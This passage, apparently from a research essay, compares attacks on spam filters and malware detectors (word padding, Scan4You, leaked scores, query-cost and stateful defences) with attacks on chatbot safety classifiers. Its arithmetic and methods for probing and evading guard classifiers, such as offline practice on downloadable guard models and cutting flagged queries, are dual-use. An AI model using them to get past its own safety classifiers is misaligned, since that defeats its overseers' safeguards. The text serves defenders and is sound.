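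Graham-Cumming tested one filter on one mailbox and doesn't say how often the final set of words worked, so the two results don't give a ratio. He called the attack impractical. POPFile learns from its owner's mail, so words that work on one person's filter may fail on another's, and sending 10,000 messages is a lot of effort for one inbox. Blocking remote images also stops the attack. In *spam classification breaker* (2004), a mailing-list post, he reported finding words without sending any test messages, by looking at public web pages that mentioned his email address. His filter associated about 40% of the uncommon words on those pages only with legitimate mail. This method worked less well than feedback.

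A filter that protects millions of mailboxes is a more attractive target. Lowd and Meek (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, 2005) attacked the same two kinds of filter as in their other Hotmail experiment, again trained on mail from many users. This time they asked how many innocent-looking words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter.

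Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but attackers needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. The best guesses were words much more frequent in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. The table compares these guesses with two attacks in which the attacker could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them.

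| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Any words that help | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| The words that help most | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first row favors the spammer who guesses without feedback, because it shows only the best of four word lists for each filter. Such a spammer wouldn't know which list to use, and the list that did best against naive Bayes (from news articles) did worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735 words. Feedback from a few thousand queries cut the padding by about half for one filter and by almost nine-tenths for the other, but a spammer willing to send longer messages could do without it.

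Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam. It was also easier to fool with feedback, because it gave a few words very large weights, and an attacker who found those words needed few others. When Lowd and Meek trained it to use smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected that shrinking the weights further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. A company that picks its classifier by accuracy alone could therefore choose the one that is worse under attack.

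Whether the queries are worth sending depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages delivered, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A chatbot company's classifier resembles the Hotmail filter in this respect, since the result of one successful search can be used across every account.

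### Retraining on the attack

Lowd and Meek also tested whether a filter could recover. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 recent messages, retrained the filters with these messages included, and tested the filters on 5,000 others. The attacker added words one at a time from a list of 1,000 good words until the message passed, giving up after 100.

Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% or 87% less spam under attack, depending on the word list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining, in three of the four cases, the filters blocked slightly more of the padded spam than they had originally blocked of the unpadded spam. In the fourth, they blocked 0.15% less. They also did no worse on ordinary spam.

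However, nobody searched the retrained filters for new words. The experiment shows that retraining can make a known word list useless, but not how many queries an attacker would need to find the next one. The defender also started with thousands of labelled examples of the attack, which a real mail provider has to collect while the attack is under way. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

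Graham-Cumming concluded from these and other early studies that filter operators should give spammers no feedback and retrain regularly. The two measures work better together. If a word list takes 60,000 queries to find and stops working within days, the spammer has to keep repeating the search.

### How spammers tested their mail

Denying spammers feedback is hard because they can open accounts with the mail provider and check which messages reach the inbox. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues saw signs of this when they infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent huge amounts of spam in 2007 and 2008. *On the Spam Campaign Trail* (2008) reports that Storm's operators ran test campaigns and kept email accounts for checking whether new message templates got past filters. In *Spamcraft* (2009), the same group counted 188 campaign runs over almost a year. They think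 nine of these were tests, because each went to less than a tenth as many addresses as any of the others.

Other spammers could test messages without any mail provider seeing the tests. For *The Underground Economy of Spam* (2011), Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained data from 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a botnet whose operators rented it out. Each of its control servers ran a private copy of SpamAssassin, a popular free filter, and automatically tested every new template against it. The customer could then adjust the text until it passed.

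SpamAssassin adds up points for each suspicious feature and normally blocks a message at 5 points. A spammer with a copy can see the score as well as the verdict, and can test as many messages as they like without the tests appearing in a mail provider's records. A provider that counted failed attempts would see only that the spammer's first message got through, and might attribute that to luck. The method works only to the extent that the provider's filter resembles the copy, which gives providers a reason to use a filter that outsiders can't download.

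Google was careful about what its own spam filter revealed. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that sorting the spam folder by score would help users find legitimate mail blocked by mistake. But it would also help spammers, whom they had found regularly testing whether their messages arrived. For the same reason, they were wary of putting scores in the technical email headers, although some users would have found them useful.

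Spammers did not always work as hard at evading filters as the variety of their messages suggests. In their first study, Kreibich and colleagues collected about 22,000 different Storm templates and took the variety as a sign of constant tuning against filters. Their second study found evidence against this. In the pharmacy campaign, more than 99% of the variation in message headers came from a number at the end of one line, which the spammers changed to imitate a common mail program. Nearly half of all campaign types used only one template. Storm mostly filled templates with random entries from word lists, and this was apparently good enough. A classifier's operator who sees thousands of versions of a message may be looking at the output of a crude randomiser rather than a deliberate search for a way past the classifier.

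### How long a trick lasted

Pu and Webb studied how long individual spam techniques lasted in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). SpamAssassin contains hundreds of small tests, each for one telltale feature, and Pu and Webb used them to track how common each feature was in three years of spam. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), 236 of the 495 features (48%) died out or nearly did, 64 (13%) persisted, and 195 (39%) fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

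Irwin and Friedman then repeated the study with 169,274 messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. They found that 51% of the features had died out, 31% persisted and 18% were mixed. Their extinction figure is close to Pu and Webb's, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own, which also count a feature as extinct if it was hardly ever present.

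In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They could then see what happened to a spamming technique after the filter began to look for it.

Many spamming techniques declined sharply. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and one kind of malformed message identifier fell from 23% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin started checking for them, and became less common only after 2008. Version 3.2.0, released in January 2007, was the best of the six versions on spam from 2006, recognising more than 65% of it, but it recognised less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every version except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compete with, did best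 on spam from the year before its release.

Some of the decline probably happened because spammers noticed the new rules and changed their messages, which is the explanation Guerra and colleagues favour. But developers write rules for whatever is common in spam at the time, and anything at its peak is likely to decline anyway. For example, Pu and Webb attributed the decline of HTML tricks for disguising words to filters, and Guerra and colleagues considered this confirmed because SpamAssassin added rules against the tricks in its June 2004 version. That release can't have started the decline, which had begun around the end of 2003. Other filters may have started it, or spammers may have dropped the tricks for unrelated reasons.

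Changes in who was sending spam make the causes even harder to separate. Stone-Gross and colleagues cite an estimate that Cutwail alone sent 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. When one botnet sends that much, an update to its software can make a technique common, and shutting down the botnet can make the technique disappear, without any spammer reacting to a filter. There were several shutdowns in this period. A hosting company that Cutwail relied on went offline in 2008 and another in 2009, and Storm stopped sending spam in September 2008 when it lost its servers. Isolating a filter's effect would have required exposing some spammers to a new version of the filter while others still faced the old one, but a public release reaches everyone.

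The archive that Guerra and colleagues used also came from spam traps, addresses that exist only to collect spam. It shows what spammers sent, including much that filters already caught. Old-fashioned spam that every version of SpamAssassin recognised fairly well still made up about 20% of the total in 2010. Another group, which the two newest versions caught about 99% of the time, made up almost half. Some of these spammers may have been using old software, or may not have known that their mail was being blocked.

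A filter can do very well on average because most spammers aren't trying very hard. Guerra and colleagues found that even the best version caught only a third of one group of messages, which made up 11% of the collection. Most of these messages dated from before 2002, and newer versions probably missed them because developers had dropped the rules against them. The researchers suggested combining old and new filters, which might also prevent the cycling seen in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game.

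### Why inboxes stayed usable

In the 2000s, most email was spam. Ramachandran and Feamster cite estimates of about 90% in early 2005. The security company Kaspersky measured between 70% and 80% on the Russian internet in 2006, and Stone-Gross and colleagues cite a worldwide figure of 89% for 2010 from Symantec, another security company.

Filters had to be very good to cope with this. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, tested six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person received in 2003 and 2004. They found that filtering by content could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail. If 900 of every 1,000 incoming messages are spam, a filter that catches 98% of them lets 18 through, so about 15% of the inbox is still spam. A filter that catches 99.7%, the rate Graham reported, lets fewer than three through.

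Kreibich and colleagues point out that better filtering forces spammers to send more to earn the same amount. The share of spam in all mail can therefore rise while the share in people's inboxes falls, so a high overall share doesn't mean that filters were failing.

Content filters also had a lot of help, including labels from recipients. Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons gave Google a steady supply of labels, and Hotmail asked volunteers to label some of their mail. Such labels make frequent retraining possible, since a filter can't learn to catch a new trick until someone has labeled examples of it.

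Taylor and colleagues write that many Gmail users rarely or never pressed the buttons and that few checked their spam folders for mistakes, so the labels are incomplete. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam and the system treats every unreported message as legitimate, most examples of the new spam are mislabelled in the training data. Google used various rules of thumb to choose its training examples, along with methods that can learn from a few labels and a large amount of unlabelled mail. Some labels are also wrong, because people press the wrong button, disagree about what counts as spam or, as Lowd and Meek note, mislabel messages on purpose.

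Chatbot companies have no equivalent of these reports for successful jailbreaks. People who receive spam have a reason to complain, but the person who receives a dangerous answer usually asked for it. Companies have to find missed attacks in other ways, such as searching their own records or paying people to look for jailbreaks. They do hear about false positives, because annoyed customers complain, but a classifier retrained mainly on those complaints would gradually become more permissive.

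Mail providers could also judge the sender. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes a system that classified whole domains, the part of an email address after the @ sign, as spammy or not. Google counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, using its automatic filter and users' reports, and sent mail from the worst sources straight to the spam folder. A spammer with a bad reputation could not get a message into an inbox by rewriting it.

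Reputation is useful only if senders can't easily impersonate each other. Two authentication standards make this harder: the Sender Policy Framework lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail, and DomainKeys Identified Mail adds a digital signature to each message. Spammers responded by creating thousands of accounts on reputable free services, including Google's, whose mail passed the authentication checks. They got people to solve the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups. Some were paid, and others thought they were unlocking a different website. The contest then depended partly on the cost of accounts, not just the wording of messages.

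Public blacklists worked in a similar way against the hijacked computers and the websites that spam advertised. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, about 13% of Cutwail's computers were on at least one blacklist within an hour of coming online, 75% within six hours and 90% within about 18. The domains in Storm's pharmacy campaign were blacklisted an average of only 18 minutes after first use. The spammers still kept using each domain for 5.6 days on average, presumably because not every mail provider checked the list. They used 557 domains over the study.

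### Twelve million emails for one sale

Spam is profitable only in bulk. In March and April 2008, members of the team that infiltrated Storm tracked about 1.5% of the botnet's output through to the advertised websites. They followed 347.5 million emails for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted 82.7 million of them, or 24%, and some of those will still have ended up in spam folders. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the website, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails.

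Emails that spread the botnet succeeded more often, but still produced only one new victim for every 265,000 sent. Of 83.7 million emails disguised as postcards, 3,827 led to a visit and 316 visitors ran the malicious program.

With returns like these, a spammer can still profit when filters block most messages, but not when they block nearly all of them. If filters halve the number that reach an inbox, the spammer has to send twice as many for the same income, and each extra batch puts more computers and domains at risk of blacklisting. Shops that sell through spam also need a bank to process card payments, so pressure on those banks can reduce the profit from spam even if every message gets through.

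Testing a filter adds little to the work of a spam campaign this large. The longest search in Lowd and Meek's table took about 69,000 queries, which is 0.02% of the number of pharmacy emails that the researchers tracked. The spammer's main difficulty is delivering millions of messages afterwards, because mail providers can see all of them and many reach people who can report them as spam.

An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon has no such second stage. A filter that stops 98% of a spammer's messages cuts the income from them by 98%. If a chatbot's classifier stops 98% of an attacker's attempts and each attempt has the same independent chance, the attacker needs 50 tries on average to get past it.

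## The record of malware detectors

Cutwail's operators could test their spam privately because anyone can download SpamAssassin. Malware authors can likewise test their code privately against antivirus software, including commercial products, because a company that sells to the public can't easily avoid selling to criminals.

The oldest way to detect malware is by signature. A signature is a pattern, such as a string of bytes, that analysts have found in a known malicious file and that rarely occurs in harmless ones. Signatures cause few false positives, but they work only after someone has found and analysed the malware. Malware writers can often evade a signature by changing the part of the file that matches it.

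Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, either on the user's computer or in an isolated test machine called a sandbox. A program that starts encrypting every document it can find is probably ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays), whatever its code looks like. The drawback is that a program has to run before it can be classified this way.

Machine-learned detectors work much like the later spam filters. They learn from large collections of malicious and harmless files, using features such as a file's structure or the system functions it calls, and then score each new file. They can recognise malware that no analyst has seen, so vendors use them alongside the other two methods.

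An attacker who has bought a malware detector can install it on a computer without an internet connection and scan version after version of the malware, with nobody counting the flags or banning the account. The attacker can also run each version to see whether it still works, which is easier than checking whether a chatbot's instructions for a weapon are correct. Some AI guard models are just as exposed, because anyone can download them. If a chatbot service uses one of these models unmodified, attackers can practise on their own copy.

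### Fifteen cents a scan

Malware that spreads widely will meet dozens of antivirus products. Buying them all and keeping them up to date is tedious, so criminals set up services that did it for a fee. The security industry calls these counter-antivirus services.

The biggest known service for testing malware against antivirus scanners was Scan4You, which opened in 2009 or earlier and went offline in 2017, after its two operators were arrested. According to The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S*, a customer paid 15 cents to upload a file, and the service checked it against 30 scanners and reported the results. That is half a cent per verdict, about ten times what UK AISI paid per query in its attack on Anthropic's classifiers. One operator, Jurijs Martisevs, pleaded guilty and agreed to a statement that Scan4You had "thousands of users" and had scanned "millions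 of malicious files".

A federal jury in Virginia convicted the other operator, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cyber-Criminal Residing in Latvia Convicted for Role in Operation of Counter Antivirus*). He received 14 years in prison. The department's later announcement, *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, describes two of his customers. One tested malware that thieves used to steal about 40 million card numbers and 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from American shops, which cost one retailer about $292 million. The other developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected over 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in fraud losses. The developer built Scan4You into Citadel so that its users could test their files without visiting the website.

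The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. The criminals evidently thought the testing was worth paying for, but it's hard to say how much of the damage depended on it, because nobody knows how well the same malware would have done untested.

The retail case suggests how few queries an attacker may need. According to The Daily Beast, the hackers submitted variations of their code four times over two weeks in November 2013, then deployed it on the Black Friday weekend. They may also have tested it elsewhere. If 30 scanners checked each file, the four submissions would have returned about 120 verdicts, each from a named product, so the hackers could see which products still detected their code. A vendor watching for a long run of blocked files would hardly have noticed four submissions.

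### What the vendors could and couldn't see

A malware author could also use a legitimate scanning service to check files against many products. The best known is VirusTotal, which stores every file it receives, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*. Vikram Thakur of Symantec testified at Bondars's trial that legitimate services share their scan results with all subscribing security companies. He called this the crucial difference from underground services, according to Symantec's *Scan4You Masterminds Found Guilty by U.S. Court*. A malware author who tests on VirusTotal may therefore be giving vendors a sample before the attack begins. Scan4You promised its customers anonymity and said it would not share information about their files.

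When attackers test their malware privately, vendors lose a labelled example for training their detectors and an early chance to write a signature. They may first encounter the malware on a victim's computer, and only if something there raises an alarm.

Private testing also makes a detector's average accuracy misleading. Suppose a detector has an independent 99% chance of flagging each new version of a piece of malware. The malware's author needs 100 scans on average to find a version that passes, which costs $15 at Scan4You's price, and then releases only that version. The detector still flags 99% of versions on average, but it misses the only one that reaches victims. Real versions resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent, but the same selection happens whenever attackers discard the versions that are flagged.

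*Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, by the antivirus company Trend Micro, explains that Scan4You had switched off the reports about files that Trend Micro's scanner normally sent back to the company. But Scan4You also let customers check whether web addresses and servers had a bad reputation, and those checks went to Trend Micro's own servers, which revealed the addresses to the company. Trend Micro watched these checks from 2012 onwards. Malware authors usually checked their addresses just before starting a campaign, so in many cases Trend Micro could block a new malicious domain before anyone had used it.

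Two other large services, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, made the same mistake, which allowed Trend Micro to compare their sizes. When Scan4You closed, Trend Micro expected its users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major service it knew was still online. The number of checks there didn't grow significantly, and Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's users had apparently stopped using such public services. That is possible, but Trend Micro's data covered only services whose checks it could see, so some users may have set up their own scanners or found a more careful provider.

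### AVCheck

By 2025 police were describing another service, AVCheck, as one of the largest in the world. On 27 May 2025 American authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized its domain and three related ones. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, so at least some of them were probably open when Scan4You closed. This is another reason to doubt that Scan4You's customers stopped testing their malware.

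AVCheck had links to two businesses that sold crypting, which uses software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could have malware crypted through one site and test it on another. Crypting services cost $15 to $1,000, according to The Record. Court filings connected one of the seized sites, cryptor.biz, to the Ryuk ransomware group and to at least 37 other investigations in 29 FBI field offices.

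Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn AVCheck's users, and said in *Key service for malware developers taken offline* that the investigation had produced key evidence about the administrators and users. A private testing service keeps its customers' files away from antivirus companies, but the customers still have to trust whoever runs it, and the police may eventually obtain its records.

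Neither announcement gave the number of customers or files, so AVCheck's size cannot be compared with Scan4You's. In January 2026 Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running the service. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* says he had reportedly moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure.

Closing these services makes private testing less convenient, especially for beginners who can't easily run 30 products themselves, but a well-funded group can still buy the products and run its own tests.

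### Moving part of the detector out of reach

Antivirus companies can make attackers' private tests less useful by keeping part of the detector on their own servers. In a cloud lookup, the antivirus program on a customer's computer sends the company a fingerprint of an unfamiliar file, or sometimes the file itself, and the company sends back a verdict. The company can also see how many other customers have the same file. Rarity is a warning sign, because a popular program usually exists in thousands of identical copies, while newly disguised malware may exist in only one. But new and custom-made software is also rare, so rarity doesn't prove that a file is malicious.

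If an attacker tests malware against a detector that runs partly on the vendor's servers and leaves the internet connection on, the vendor may receive the sample. With the connection off, the test covers only the part of the detector installed on the computer, and a file that passes may still be caught on a victim's machine. Scan4You had this problem with web addresses. It could check files locally, but the reputation data for web addresses was on Trend Micro's servers, so it had to send queries there.

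Sharing malware samples makes a successful evasion less useful to the attacker. Once one company identifies a malicious file, others can add it to their own detectors, so an attack in one country can help protect customers in another. The attacker may be able to disguise the file again, but has to do more work to reach each group of victims.

Fast updates have a similar effect, because a test result is valid only for the version of the detector that the attacker tested. Suppose an attacker spends $30 on 200 scans to find a version of the malware that passes. The testing costs $1 per day of use if that malware stays undetected for 30 days, but $30 per day if the vendor catches it after one day. Even that is trivial for a criminal who expects to steal millions, so fast updates help mainly by taking up the attacker's time and cutting attacks short. They do little against an attacker who needs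 only an hour. The checks that Trend Micro saw came just before campaigns began, which would make sense if criminals knew that older results might be out of date.

These measures resemble what a chatbot company can do with a classifier that runs entirely on its own servers. The company can then, in principle, see every test against the real system. An attacker who wants to test in private needs a substitute that behaves similarly.

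### A score in the email headers

An attacker can get a substitute by training it on the original's answers. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes how this could be done with versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. This commercial product, which screens companies' mail, wrote scores into the headers of the emails it processed. An outsider could collect these scores, use them to build a "copy-cat" machine-learning model, and study the model to learn how to write malicious emails that would get better scores.

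A copy of the classifier lets the attacker search privately for messages that evade it. The attacker needs the real system only to get training examples and perhaps for a final check. Counting blocked messages won't reveal much of this activity, especially since the attacker can also get scores from ordinary legitimate emails.

An attacker who sees scores can also tell which of two blocked messages came closer to passing, which removes the main difficulty of searching for a message that gets past a strong yes-or-no classifier.

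The copy can be wrong about many emails and still help the attacker if it correctly identifies some of the features that lower the score. Only a few of the changes based on it need to work on the real filter.

INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. A number in an email header does damage only when an attacker collects many of them and uses them well, so a company that looks only for immediate harm may underestimate a leak like this. Proofpoint's scores were in the technical headers, where Google's engineers had been wary of putting theirs. Any precise output that outsiders can collect in bulk deserves the same caution, even if the company meant it for troubleshooting.

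### Testing on malware from the future

Outsiders could learn too much about Proofpoint's filter. With malware detectors, vendors and researchers have instead had trouble finding out how good their own products are. Many published tests made the detectors look better than they would be in use.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined detectors for malicious Android apps, some of which had reported $F_1$ scores of up to 0.99. The $F_1$ score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If $TP$ is the number of malicious files it catches, $FP$ the number of harmless files it flags and $FN$ the number of malicious files it misses, then

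$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Pendlebury and colleagues argue that two common mistakes had inflated malware detectors' scores of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

The first mistake, which researchers often make, is to mix files from several years and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The detector may then train on malware from December and be tested on malware from the previous March. In real use, it would have to recognise December's malware without having seen any. A random split hides the effect of drift, and can also put malware from the same family in both sets.

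The second mistake is to test on an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless files. Take a detector that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless files. Nothing about the detector changes between the rows of this table, which assumes 10,000 files in each case:

| Share of files that are malicious | Malware caught | Malware missed | Harmless files flagged | $F_1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
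| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 180 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 198 | 0.48 |

In the last row, two out of three flags are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, where dangerous requests are a tiny share of traffic. A guard model that does very well on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts may still produce more false positives in deployment than its operator can handle.

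Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed rules for realistic tests: every training file must be older than every test file, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. They applied these rules to three published detectors, using 129,000 apps that spanned more than three years. They also introduced a measure of how well a detector lasts, called area under time. If $f(k)$ is its performance in month $k$ of a test lasting $N$ months, the measure is

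$$\mathrm{AUT}(f,N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}$$

For example, a detector with monthly $F_1$ scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 has an area under time of 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 every month. The first detector is nearly useless in the long term unless someone retrains it, while the second might be fine for another year. It is therefore better to look at the monthly scores too.

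One remedy they evaluated is active learning, in which the detector picks the new files that would be most useful for its training and people label only those. This saves labour, but the detector may not pick malware that it confidently mistakes for something harmless. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. A company that updates its detector regularly therefore still needs to keep measuring how it does on new files.

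These tests measured drift in a collection of existing apps. The apps' developers weren't probing the three research detectors, although some had probably adapted to commercial ones. An attacker who can query a detector might reduce its accuracy much faster than these tests suggest.

EMBER2024, a public dataset of more than 3.2 million files in six formats, comes a little closer to testing that. It includes a "challenge" set of malicious files that antivirus products failed to detect at first. This set is more useful here than a random sample, which would contain a lot of old malware that almost any product would recognise. But it doesn't show how the files got through. Some attackers may have tested and revised their files for weeks, and others may have been lucky. The files are also fixed, so catching all of them only shows that a new detector can stop attacks designed for other detectors.

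### Contests with attackers who adapt

In the first Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, held in 2019, participants received 50 malicious Windows programs and complete copies of three machine-learned detectors. They had to alter the programs to evade the detectors without changing what the programs did. The winner got all 50 past all three detectors.

Contestants in that test had the most feedback possible, since they could examine the detectors' inner workings and try as many versions as they liked on their own computers. The detectors also judged files without running them. A commercial product would have had a second chance to catch the same programs by monitoring their behaviour as they ran, so the perfect score doesn't mean that all 50 would have succeeded against a real company.

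From 2020 the organisers made the contest more like an attack on an online service. Contestants no longer received the malware detectors and could only submit files and see the verdicts. Ties went to the contestant who had used fewer queries, which rewarded planning over indiscriminate submission. Contestants could still do much of that planning by practising on public detectors and submitting only the most promising files. The query count in such a contest therefore covers only the part of the attack that reached the target, and excludes the work done beforehand.

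## Laboratory experiments on counting flags and spotting a search

The later malware contests counted all queries equally, but real services may penalise the ones they flag. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore proposed a measure that counts flags separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

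Here the attacker pays $c_0$ for every query, whether or not the classifier flags it, and each flag adds a further $c_{\text{flagged}}$. The attacker sends $Q_{\text{total}}$ queries altogether, and the classifier flags $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ of them.

They applied this measure to image classifiers, the subject of most experiments of this kind. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier would block and searches for a version that passes but looks nearly the same to a person. The only feedback is the classifier's label.

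Debenedetti and colleagues tried five existing attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In every case, the classifier flagged about half of the queries or more. An attack called HopSkipJump typically needed 1,752 queries, of which the classifier flagged 953. Another, RayS, needed 328, of which it flagged 244. This is expected of attacks that explore the decision boundary, since roughly half of the inputs close to a boundary are on the wrong side of it.

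### What a flag has to cost

An attacker can avoid some flags by sending more queries. In the earlier example of a filter with one secret threshold, the halving search takes 20 queries, and the filter blocks around ten of them. A sender who starts at 0 and goes up in steps of a millionth gets only one block, but may need a million queries. The sender can instead go up in steps of a thousandth until the first block, then cover the last gap in steps of a millionth. This takes at most about 2,000 queries and leads to two blocks. Cutting the blocks from around ten to two therefore adds at most about 2,000 queries, while avoiding the second block can add nearly a million.

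Debenedetti and colleagues modified the image attacks to send fewer queries that would be flagged, even if that meant sending more that wouldn't be, and cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the modified attacks needed only a few times as many unflagged queries as before, but others needed hundreds of times as many or more.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a flag. Suppose someone changes an attack with 953 flagged and 799 unflagged queries so that it has 1.8 times fewer flags but 350 times more unflagged queries. It now has about 529 flags and 279,650 unflagged queries, or 280,179 queries in total. The attacker has avoided 424 flags by sending 278,427 extra queries. The two versions cost the same when

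$$\frac{c_{\text{flagged}}}{c_0} = \frac{280{,}179 - 1{,}752}{953 - 529} \approx 657$$

The change is therefore worthwhile only if one flag hurts the attacker more than roughly 660 normal queries do. Pairing 1.8 with 350 is illustrative, because they are the most favourable ends of two separate ranges. The other rows of the table use pairs of ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues measured together.

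| Attack | Flags before | Flags after | Unflagged queries before | Unflagged queries after | Break-even price of a flag, in normal queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustrative pairing | 953 | 529 | 799 | 279,650 | 660 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 611 | 799 | 1,130,000 | 3,300 |
| RayS | 244 | 103 | 84 | 287 | 0.4 |

The modified RayS is better for the attacker almost regardless of how much harm a flag does, while the modified HopSkipJump is worth using only if flags do a lot of harm. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two attacks measure changes to the picture. RayS may change every pixel as long as none changes much, but HopSkipJump had to keep the combined change small in this test. Nelson and colleagues' theorems also gave very different query counts depending on how the attacker measured the size of a change.

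Debenedetti and colleagues used the rules Facebook and Twitter published in 2023 to estimate that a flag on such a platform costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary upload. The break-even price for HopSkipJump lies within that range, so it's unclear whether the modified version would save money. The sums may be small for a chatbot. At the price per query that UK AISI paid in its attack on Anthropic's classifiers, 660 queries cost 33 cents and 3,300 cost $1.65.

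The researchers also attacked a commercial nudity detector, using 200 images. The original RayS typically needed 225 queries and triggered 172 flags, while the modified version needed 311 queries and triggered 79 flags. Facebook restricted accounts for a day after seven flags. Under that rule, an attacker would need 25 accounts with the original RayS and 12 with the modified version.

Avoiding as many flags as possible doesn't always give an attacker the lowest weighted total of queries, especially if a flag counts only ten times as much as a normal query. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026) presents attacks that take both weights into account. On standard image collections, these attacks had lower weighted totals than earlier ones across a range of weights, and in some settings they changed the picture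 up to 40% less. A total measured with today's attacks is therefore only an upper limit on what a better attacker would need.

### Recognising a search by its repetition

The cost formula treats each query separately. But an attacker who replaces 424 flags with more than 250,000 other queries leaves different evidence, because most of those queries are slight variations on one picture. Sequence monitoring, which research papers often call stateful defence, looks for this evidence by judging a series of queries together, within or across accounts.

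Most of these systems reduce each query to a compact fingerprint and store it, because keeping and comparing whole pictures would take too much space and time. When a new query arrives, the system compares its fingerprint with the stored ones. If the match is suspiciously close, the system rejects the query, closes the account or runs a check that needs more computation.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, described an early system for images. A neural network turns each picture into a fingerprint, which is a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network to give similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike, even if one is brighter or slightly rotated. For each new picture, the system finds the 50 most similar ones from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the system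 closes the account. The researchers chose the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.

Two unmodified attacks still succeeded every time against this system. One took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one detection per 51 queries, which is nearly as fast as the system can react, because it needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison. If every detection closes an account, an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to get a single altered picture through. That is expensive, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can get accounts cheaply.

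Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed *Blacklight* for attackers with many accounts. It compares a fingerprint of each query with those of earlier queries from all users and rejects matches. To make the fingerprint, Blacklight rounds the picture's pixel values to remove tiny changes, then divides the picture into many overlapping strips. It converts each strip into a code with a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and keeps 50 of the codes. Blacklight flags the picture if more than 25 of these codes match those of any one earlier picture.

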